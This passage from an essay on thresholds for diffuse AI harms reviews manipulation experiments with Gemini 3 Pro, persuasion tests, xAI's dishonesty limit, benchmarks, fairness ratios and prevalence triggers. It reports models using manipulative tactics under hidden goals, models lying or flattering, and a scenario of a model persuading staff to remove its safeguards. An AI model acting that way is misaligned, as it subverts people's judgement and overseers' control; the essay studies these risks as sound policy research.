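Google's reasoning depends on people noticing the manipulation, but a voter who slowly comes to distrust election officials may never connect that distrust to the chatbot that encouraged it.

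Google has also added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. None of them covers manipulation, even though manipulation seems especially likely to cause harm below the severe level. Google says it may add more of these thresholds as its threat models develop.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Google has done more than any other developer here to find out whether its threshold is testable. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India). Each country had one study on public policy, one on investments and one on health supplements.

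Participants first marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds of them then talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the person to put more money into the riskier of two funds. For half of these people, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and for the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. The rest of the participants read a set of one-sided cards instead, so the experiment compared a biased chatbot with biased reading material.

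Afterwards the researchers asked people to act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment to support a campaign, back an investment or try a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

The chatbot was better than the cards in some subjects but not in others:

- On public policy, people who talked to it were more likely to harden their opinion, switch sides or agree to sign a petition. They were not detectably more likely to donate.
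- On investments, they were more likely to harden their opinion or switch, and also more likely to stake their own bonus.
- On health, the model with manipulative instructions got more people to switch than the cards did. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening an opinion people already had.

Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

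The researchers also measured propensity by having an AI grader search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how many people they persuaded on policy, so the more frequent use of these tactics seems to have made little difference.

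This makes it hard to decide what a threshold should limit. A limit on tactics would be fairly easy to check, and Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it is an attempt to get around their judgement. But the number of tactics is a poor predictor of how many people will change their minds. A limit on changed minds would be closer to Google's threshold, but it would also apply to honest arguments that work, which is why the researchers call this measure "persuasive efficacy".

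Thorough testing would also take a lot of people. Results from one subject or country don't carry over to another, so a developer would need a separate study for each combination that matters. Covering five subjects in ten countries would take 50 studies, or roughly 56,000 participants at the same average of about 1,120 per study. The developer might want to repeat the studies for its next model.

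Ethics also limits the tests. Researchers may not risk ruining volunteers' finances, so the studies used small stakes. Akbulut and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that minor harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, so they are worth measuring in themselves. In Google's own summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

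Tests for biological weapons have the same limits. The laboratory trial of novices was too small to settle much, whereas the manipulation studies found clear effects. Developers can hardly justify leaving manipulation out of a framework by claiming that they can test for weapons much better.

Google now bases its manipulation tests for new models on this method, starting with Gemini 3 Pro. An experiment can show that a model makes people more likely to switch funds than a set of cards does, but someone still has to judge how large that increase must be before it amounts to severe harm across a whole country.

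### Whether persuasiveness has a natural cut-off

That judgement is harder because persuasiveness, on the evidence so far, does not rise sharply at any point, unlike the chance of completing a ten-step attack. In large experiments summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that neither model size nor personalisation was among the main influences on how persuasive a model was. The amount of factual information in its replies mattered most. Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in the United States, Canada and Poland, that AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

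If so, a developer can't expect a larger model to bring a sudden jump in danger. A smaller model told to pack its answers with facts might be more persuasive than a larger one without that instruction.

OpenAI's tests are consistent with this, because its more capable models were not reliably more persuasive. People comparing short political messages by o1 and GPT-4o preferred o1's only 47.1% of the time, although o1 was much better at reasoning. In a game where one model has to trick another into saying a secret word, o1 did better than GPT-4o. But when OpenAI ran the game again to test deep research, the small model o3-mini won 62% of the time and deep research only 24%, which was worse than GPT-4o.

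All these results come from models well behind the current best, so they can't rule out a jump in persuasive ability in more capable models. OpenAI's old critical level described the result of such a jump, a model able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. A company could keep a threshold there as a precaution, even if it handled ordinary persuasion another way. It would protect poorly against the manipulation current models are already capable of, because that grows gradually and has no obvious point at which to set a threshold.

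The finding about facts also makes it harder to choose a safeguard. To stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, a developer can block a narrow range of information that few honest users need. But the information that makes a model persuasive about taxes or vaccines also makes it useful to someone trying to understand those subjects.

### Karnofsky's threshold: persuasion per dollar

Karnofsky instead proposed a threshold for models that dramatically increase the number of people a professional persuader can win over per dollar spent. He included it among his six possible thresholds despite his earlier doubts about preparing for harms that build up over many small incidents. He acknowledged that the damage from a manipulated election is hard to price, but thought it could plausibly be large enough to qualify.

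Measuring cost answers part of OpenAI's complaint that real persuasion depends on distribution, because distribution is most of the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that television advertising costs a campaign $200 for each vote it changes. A conversation with a chatbot costs 10 cents to run and changes one vote in 50, which comes to $5 a vote. But if the campaign also has to spend $6 on advertising to get each person to start talking, the cost is:

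($6.00 + $0.10) ÷ 0.02 = $305 per vote.

The chatbot is now worse value than television. Making it ten times cheaper to run would save the campaign less than $5 a vote, while making it twice as persuasive would halve the cost to about $153 a vote. A company whose chatbot people already use every day would not have to pay the $6. The same model could therefore be below the threshold when a political campaign uses it and far above it when the company that owns it does.

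Karnofsky's test is a randomised experiment. Specialists in persuasion would design the best campaign they could with the model, for instance by having it learn about each person and adjust its arguments. Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to this campaign or a traditional one, and compare the groups' opinions or voting plans afterwards. Studies of television advertising and door-to-door canvassing already provide estimates of what it costs to change a vote, so the testers would have a baseline to compare the model against.

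Karnofsky expects such experiments to be relatively cheap and quick. They also have the advantage of testing a whole strategy instead of a single message. But they would overstate the effect if they stopped too early. GPT-4o's conversations had almost no effect left after a week, and a campaign gains little from changing voters' minds if they change back by election day. The experiments may also overstate the effect because volunteers pay attention when asked to, whereas most voters can leave the conversation.

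It is harder to decide what a developer should do with a model that crosses the threshold. For weapons, the answer is to keep the capability away from almost everyone, but Karnofsky points out that this could backfire with persuasion. When he wrote in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both banned the use of their models for political persuasion. If models became very good at it, the ban would stop campaigns that follow the rules and give an advantage to those willing to break them or steal a model. It might be safer to let everyone use the models for persuasion, so that each side could answer the other.

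He also saw the objection that if anyone may buy persuasion, those with the most money or computing power can buy the most, and wealth would turn into political power more easily than it does now. Open access also does little for someone facing a persuader with no opponent. Rival candidates can answer each other's arguments, but no one argues the other side when a chatbot pressures a lonely man to keep paying for its company.

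Karnofsky suggests that crossing the threshold should start an intensive review. The reviewers would ask whether the model persuades with true information, with false claims or by presenting known facts in a new way, and whether it favours some opinions over others. Any restrictions they chose would have to withstand governments trying to steal the model and, in the most extreme case, the model itself trying to talk the company's employees into removing its safeguards.

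A review is a much weaker promise than a delay until named safeguards are ready, though developers have a stronger case here than they did on testing. OpenAI showed that a company can set a threshold for persuasion in advance and test for it with human participants, so critics are right that measurement did not force it to drop the category. But nobody has yet named a safeguard that would reduce the danger of a very persuasive model as clearly as secure weights and filters reduce the danger of one that understands pathogens. OpenAI's appeal to society-wide solutions is best read as an admission of this.

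Manipulative tactics are easier to deal with than persuasive power, because a developer can try to train a model not to use them without making it worse at explaining things. Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics in 8.8% of its replies on policy when it had a hidden goal and no instructions to use them. A developer could promise to withhold any model that exceeds some lower rate on the same test until further training brings the rate down. The trigger would be a propensity, which the European code allows a company to include in its tiers, and the developer would control the safeguard.

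## Thresholds and triggers proposed for diffuse harms

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has already tried a limit on a propensity, though for lying instead of manipulation. In December 2025 xAI (2025) promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the tester presses it to lie.

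xAI's limit on how often a model could lie was a real if-then commitment. The company could run the test before release and, if a model failed, train it further or give it stricter standing instructions. But the limit was very lenient. A model that lied in 49 of 100 tests would have passed.

xAI also left the causal path from the test to any particular harm unclear. It put the limit in its section on loss of control, on the view that a tendency to deceive could make such scenarios more likely. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary on an earlier version with the same limit, objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". The test isn't a close match for everyday misinformation either, because chatbots often mislead people just by agreeing with them.

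xAI (2026) dropped the number from the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026. The company still says it trains its models against deception and sycophancy, and that it releases a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't publish the level it accepts. A numerical limit on weapons disappeared as well. In December, a model could be deployed only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI's retreat is therefore no evidence that numbers suit weapons better than dishonesty.

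### Grading a chatbot's answers

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that runs AI benchmarks, uses a scale with several thresholds. Its AILuminate benchmark tests a chatbot with prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, including hate, suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and money. AI graders count the answers that break the benchmark's rules.

MLCommons compares the result with that of a reference system. The reference combines the results of the two best-performing open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A chatbot with more than three times as many bad answers as the reference is "Poor", and one with more than one and a half times as many is "Fair". "Good" covers the range from half to one and a half times as many, and "Very Good" is less than half. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, requiring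 that fewer than 0.1% of answers break the rules.

These thresholds have already changed. In the trial version, described in AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), the worst rating began at four times as many bad answers as the reference, and the second-worst began at twice as many. A chatbot with 3.5 times as many would have received the second-worst rating in April 2024 and the worst in December.

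A chatbot's grade can also change when the chatbot itself stays the same. Suppose the reference gives bad answers 2% of the time and a chatbot gives them 2.5% of the time. The chatbot's rate is 1.25 times the reference's, which earns a "Good". If better small models come out and the reference rate falls to 1%, the same chatbot is at 2.5 times the reference and drops to "Fair". This usefully pushes companies to keep up with one another, but it sets no fixed limit on harm, because a more dangerous chatbot could still earn a "Good" if the reference got worse.

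The benchmark also misses much of these diffuse harms. The first full version tested only single prompts and replies in English, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). MLCommons left out bias because measuring it requires a longer context or repeated interactions, as does measuring a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

An AILuminate grade has no automatic consequence, so someone would have to add one. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy any chatbot graded below "Very Good", or a developer could promise not to release one. AILuminate would then meet several of the conditions for an if-then commitment. It is clear enough how bad advice about suicide could lead to a death, the test is available before release, and developers know how to train a model to answer better.

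### The Berkeley recommendations

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is the broadest attempt to write thresholds for diffuse harms. It lists toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption alongside weapons and cyberattack. The first draft, in November 2024, covered only capabilities that people could misuse. Raman and colleagues widened it after workshops with outside experts, reasoning that the most probable insidious risks would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in important areas of life.

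The table gives some of their thresholds in shortened form. The last column is an assessment of when anyone could know that a model had crossed each threshold.

| Risk | Threshold | When someone could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack | Before release, roughly |
| Toxicity | The model produces illegal toxic content on request, or its output has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations | Before release for the first part, afterwards for the second |
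| Discrimination | The model's bias is worse than industry standards accept, and outcomes differ substantially between groups | Partly before release |
| Misinformation | False output causes immediate severe harm, which faster spread could make worse | After release |
| Socioeconomic disruption | The system can displace a substantial number of jobs without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to live | Mostly after release |

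The threshold for illegal content is the easiest to apply, because the law already defines what is illegal and a tester can ask the model for it. But taken literally, the threshold would stop almost every release. Raman and colleagues themselves write that people can trivially get around virtually all guardrails, so a persistent tester would eventually get something illegal out of nearly any model. A usable version would need a maximum rate or a limit on how hard the tester may try.

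For discrimination, Raman and colleagues suggest that a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between two groups' outcomes typically indicates little significant disparity. They add that the ratio is meaningful only if testers also check combinations of characteristics. A hiring model might be fair on average to women and to older applicants but still reject too many older women.

The range has a small flaw, which is that the same gap between two groups can pass or fail depending on which group the tester puts on top of the ratio. If one group gets loans 82% as often as another, the ratio is 0.82, which is inside the range. Dividing the other way gives 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22, which is outside it.

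The threshold for jobs depends partly on what a model can do and partly on government policy, since people who lose their jobs could have a basic income in one country and no means to live in another. The same model could therefore cross the threshold in one country but not the other. A developer could find out before release which tasks its model can do, but not how a parliament will respond to unemployment.

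Raman and colleagues say a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Most of their own thresholds do not yet meet that standard. One example for misinformation uses placeholders instead of numbers, with a reach rate of "x%" and engagement of "y%". The vagueness also extends beyond diffuse harms, since the weapons threshold depends on the word "substantially", which they define only as something greater than detectable. They offer the list as a starting point and argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

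The thresholds they propose for weapons and misinformation differ more in their consequences than in their wording. For weapons, they think a strict threshold could stop development or deployment if good tests exist. For misinformation, they suggest keeping a model out of some uses, or requiring measures to reduce the harm, instead of halting development. Restricting some uses makes sense for a model that is unreliable about medicines but good at writing code.

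### The four-fifths rule

The figure of 0.8 in the Berkeley range also appears in the four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If an employer selects applicants from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate, the rule generally counts this as evidence of adverse impact.

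Suppose an employer selects 60% of the applicants from one group and 42% from another:

42 ÷ 60 = 0.70.

This is below 0.80. According to Mondaq, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must then carry out a formal study to show that the procedure is related to the job. Such a study might show that a lifting test is related to warehouse work but not to an accounting job.

The rule has the form of an if-then commitment, with a measure, a number fixed in advance and a required response. It measures an outcome, regardless of the employer's intentions or the selection tool's capabilities. This suits the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, contrasts disparate impact with disparate treatment, which is intentional.

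A developer could run the same calculation on a hiring model before releasing it, by having the model rank a few thousand old applications. That would satisfy the condition of a pre-release test, at least for the jobs and applicants in the sample. Safeguards are also available, since the developer can change the model or the employer can stop using it. The reason to act early is the weakest point. The rule ordinarily applies only after the employer has turned people down, although compensation can repair more of that damage than it could after an epidemic.

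The 0.8 threshold is crude. If an employer picks six of ten applicants from one group and four of ten from another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.67, but picking one more person from the second group raises it to 0.83. The rule can also miss large gaps. An employer that accepts 99% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it rejects applicants from the second group 20 times as often.

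In the current, more basic dispute, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the American government, concluded on June 9, 2026 that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment law. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, employers could be liable for unequal results whatever they had intended, and this pressured them to discriminate by race to avoid liability. For example, an employer with a ratio of 0.78 might quietly favour a few applicants from one group to get back above 0.80.

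The government has begun to dismantle the rule. Its personnel agency removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring regulations, effective July 31, though NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers in *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reported, and the change would not bind other agencies. Employers would face liability for disparate impact even without the guidelines, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026).

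Both sides can agree that 42 ÷ 60 is 0.70 and still disagree about whether unequal results should have legal consequences when nobody intended them, so better statistics would not settle the dispute. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's view that agreement is harder to reach on some social harms than on weapons. Still, employers and agencies used the rule for nearly fifty years, so people can evidently work with a threshold without agreeing on what fairness is.

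### Counting users instead of harm

European lawmakers avoided measuring harm by setting a threshold for size. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine takes on extra duties once it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission applied this threshold to ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

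By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks posed by the designated service, including risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Outside researchers could use that access to study some causal questions that transcripts alone can't answer.

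ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about 3.5 times the threshold. Only search users are counted because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and a lonely teenager's nightly conversations may involve no searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but it is not yet clear whether the Commission will agree.

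Total harm depends on how many users a product has and how often it harms them, but a user count measures only the first. A service with 45 million users that seriously harms one in 100,000 of them harms 450 people. A companion app with one million users that harms one in 500 harms 2,000 people, yet it would fall far below the threshold.

The rule is also slow, as the designation came three years after Vermeulen and Lemoine explored ways to bring ChatGPT under it. Crossing the threshold requires a company to investigate and reduce risks, but doesn't stop it from releasing anything. These duties are easier to justify than a ban for a product that nobody has shown to be harmful.

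A developer could use the number of users more effectively, however, because it knows in advance who will receive an update. OpenAI, for example, could promise not to make a model ChatGPT's default for more than 45 million people until it passes a stricter test for emotional reliance. A model for a few thousand programmers would not need that test. The trigger would then come before the harm, at the scale where even a small problem in each conversation would affect a very large number of people.

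### Triggers for economic support

For job losses, a government is the natural party to make the promise. Raman and colleagues give no number for "a substantial number of jobs", but economists have written exact triggers for a similar purpose. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send people payments once the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months. If the low was 4.0%, the payments would start at 4.5%.

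Sahm designed the rule for recessions, but a government worried about AI could use a similar one without proving that AI had caused the rise in unemployment. People who lose their jobs need the money whether AI or a fall in house prices was responsible. The cause would matter if the rule were used to hold back a model, and nobody could trace a half-point rise in unemployment to one company's release.

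A trigger based on the general unemployment rate could miss the people AI affects first. If firms stop hiring junior staff, some graduates will stay at university and not count as unemployed. A government could instead track the hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, but a narrower measure is noisier and would cause more false alarms.

Like the four-fifths rule in ordinary use, this trigger applies only after people have been hurt. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the response repairs the damage. Payments that arrive quickly can replace much of a lost income, though they may not replace a career, and they can't help someone who died after months of delusional conversations with a chatbot.

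### How a prevalence trigger could work

The most direct threshold for emotional harm would be a limit on its prevalence. As an invented example, suppose a company promises that no more than 0.10% of conversations will show signs of unhealthy attachment, and that it will restore the previous model within a week if the share exceeds that limit. To keep this promise, the company must first be able to detect a breach.

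It can't read every conversation, so it reads a random sample. If the true share has risen to 0.15%, it wants an 80% chance of noticing. If the share is still 0.10%, it wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The sample it needs is:

((1.645 × √(0.001 × 0.999) + 0.842 × √(0.0015 × 0.9985)) ÷ 0.0005)² ≈ 28,600 conversations.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. In a sample of this size, the company would expect about 29 cases if the share were at the limit and about 43 if it had risen to 0.15%. It would act if it found 38 or more.

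At two minutes per conversation, reading the sample takes about 950 hours, or a week's work for 24 people. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford that. Smaller changes require much larger samples. The company would need about 640,000 conversations to tell 0.11% from 0.10%.

#### Why a classifier can't do the job alone

The company might prefer to have an AI classifier read every conversation. Suppose the classifier catches every real case and flags only 1% of harmless conversations. If 0.1% of 100,000 conversations are real cases, it flags those 100 and 999 harmless ones, or about ten false flags for every real case.

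As with OpenAI's estimates of distress, a small change in the detector can therefore look like a change in harm. An increase in the error rate from 1% to 1.05% would add about as many flags as a 50% rise in real cases, and an automatic trigger could force the company to withdraw a safe model.

The remedy is to combine the classifier with human review. The classifier reads the 28,600 conversations and flags about 315, which people can read in about ten hours instead of the 950 it would take to read them all. They should also read a sample of the unflagged conversations, since a real classifier misses some cases. The company should keep its definition constant and use the same classifier for each comparison, or run the old and new versions side by side when it makes a change. Clinicians will still disagree about borderline cases, as they did about ChatGPT's replies, so an outside body should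 probably check some of their decisions.

#### Who has to prove what

With a trigger at 38 cases, the company keeps its model unless there is strong evidence that the share is above the limit. The company could instead take on the burden of showing that the share is below the limit. For uplift tests, Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer might check whether the upper end of the uncertainty range is below the threshold, and collect a larger sample if the range overlaps the threshold.

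That rule is much stricter in this example. To be 95% confident that the true share was below 0.10%, the company would have to find 19 cases or fewer. If it found between 20 and 37, it could not tell from the sample whether the model was over or under the limit. The stricter rule would then require the company to act or keep looking, while the other would let it carry on.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI took the stricter approach to biology, adding safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. A company could apply the same reasoning to users' attachment. It would have less excuse for staying uncertain, because collecting more conversations is much easier than running another laboratory trial.

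#### Acting after some harm has occurred

However well a company designs this trigger, it can't fire until people show signs of harm. If all 800 million weekly users get the new model at once and 0.15% become too attached, 1.2 million people are affected before the company responds, though some of them may have been too attached before the release.

A staged release makes this number much smaller. If the company first gives the model to 1% of users, or 8 million people, 0.15% of them is 12,000, and the company still has far more conversations than it needs for the sample. It then extends the release only if the prevalence is below the limit. The trigger still depends on observed harm, but for the other 99% of users it works like a test before release.

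Staged release works best for problems that show up quickly. It would have suited the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which users noticed immediately. A dependence that takes six months to develop would not show up in a two-week trial, and a company is unlikely to wait six months at each stage. For slow harms, the company would have to rely on proxy tests of the model's replies before release and use the prevalence limit to check those tests.

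The if-then form can therefore be kept with a different "if". None of these triggers for emotional harm depends on whether a model has a particular capability, but the condition can instead be based on behaviour, the number of users or prevalence. The later the measurement comes, however, the more people are left unprotected. For an engineered epidemic, a trigger based on observed harm would be useless.

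### Whether any threshold is found

These lines could suggest that every threshold is chosen rather than discovered. No experiment showed that a platform with 45 million users is dangerous while one with 44 million is safe, or that discrimination begins at 79%. The same applies to catastrophic risks, where OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of victims and California's at more than 50.

The claim is right as far as it goes, but some chosen lines have better reasons behind them than others. Most American states set the blood alcohol limit for driving at 0.08%, and Utah sets it at 0.05%. Crash risk rises gradually through both figures. People can measure that rise and argue about how much risk to accept, and police can enforce either limit. A limit of 0.0001% or 2% would clearly be a mistake.

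Evidence narrows the choice of threshold more when the danger rises steeply, as it may with attacks, than when a harm grows linearly. But with linear growth, a small error in placing the threshold changes the harm only a little, while on a steep curve the same error could multiply the danger several times over. So if emotional harm has no natural cut-off, the exact threshold also matters less.

If someone has to choose a threshold, it matters who does. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough, noting that food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. Public bodies can also choose badly, as critics of the four-fifths rule think they did, but their thresholds can be harder to remove. Nearly fifty years after the four-fifths rule was adopted,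 the EEOC needs a formal proposal and a White House review to withdraw it, while xAI could remove its limit on dishonesty by publishing a new version of its own document.
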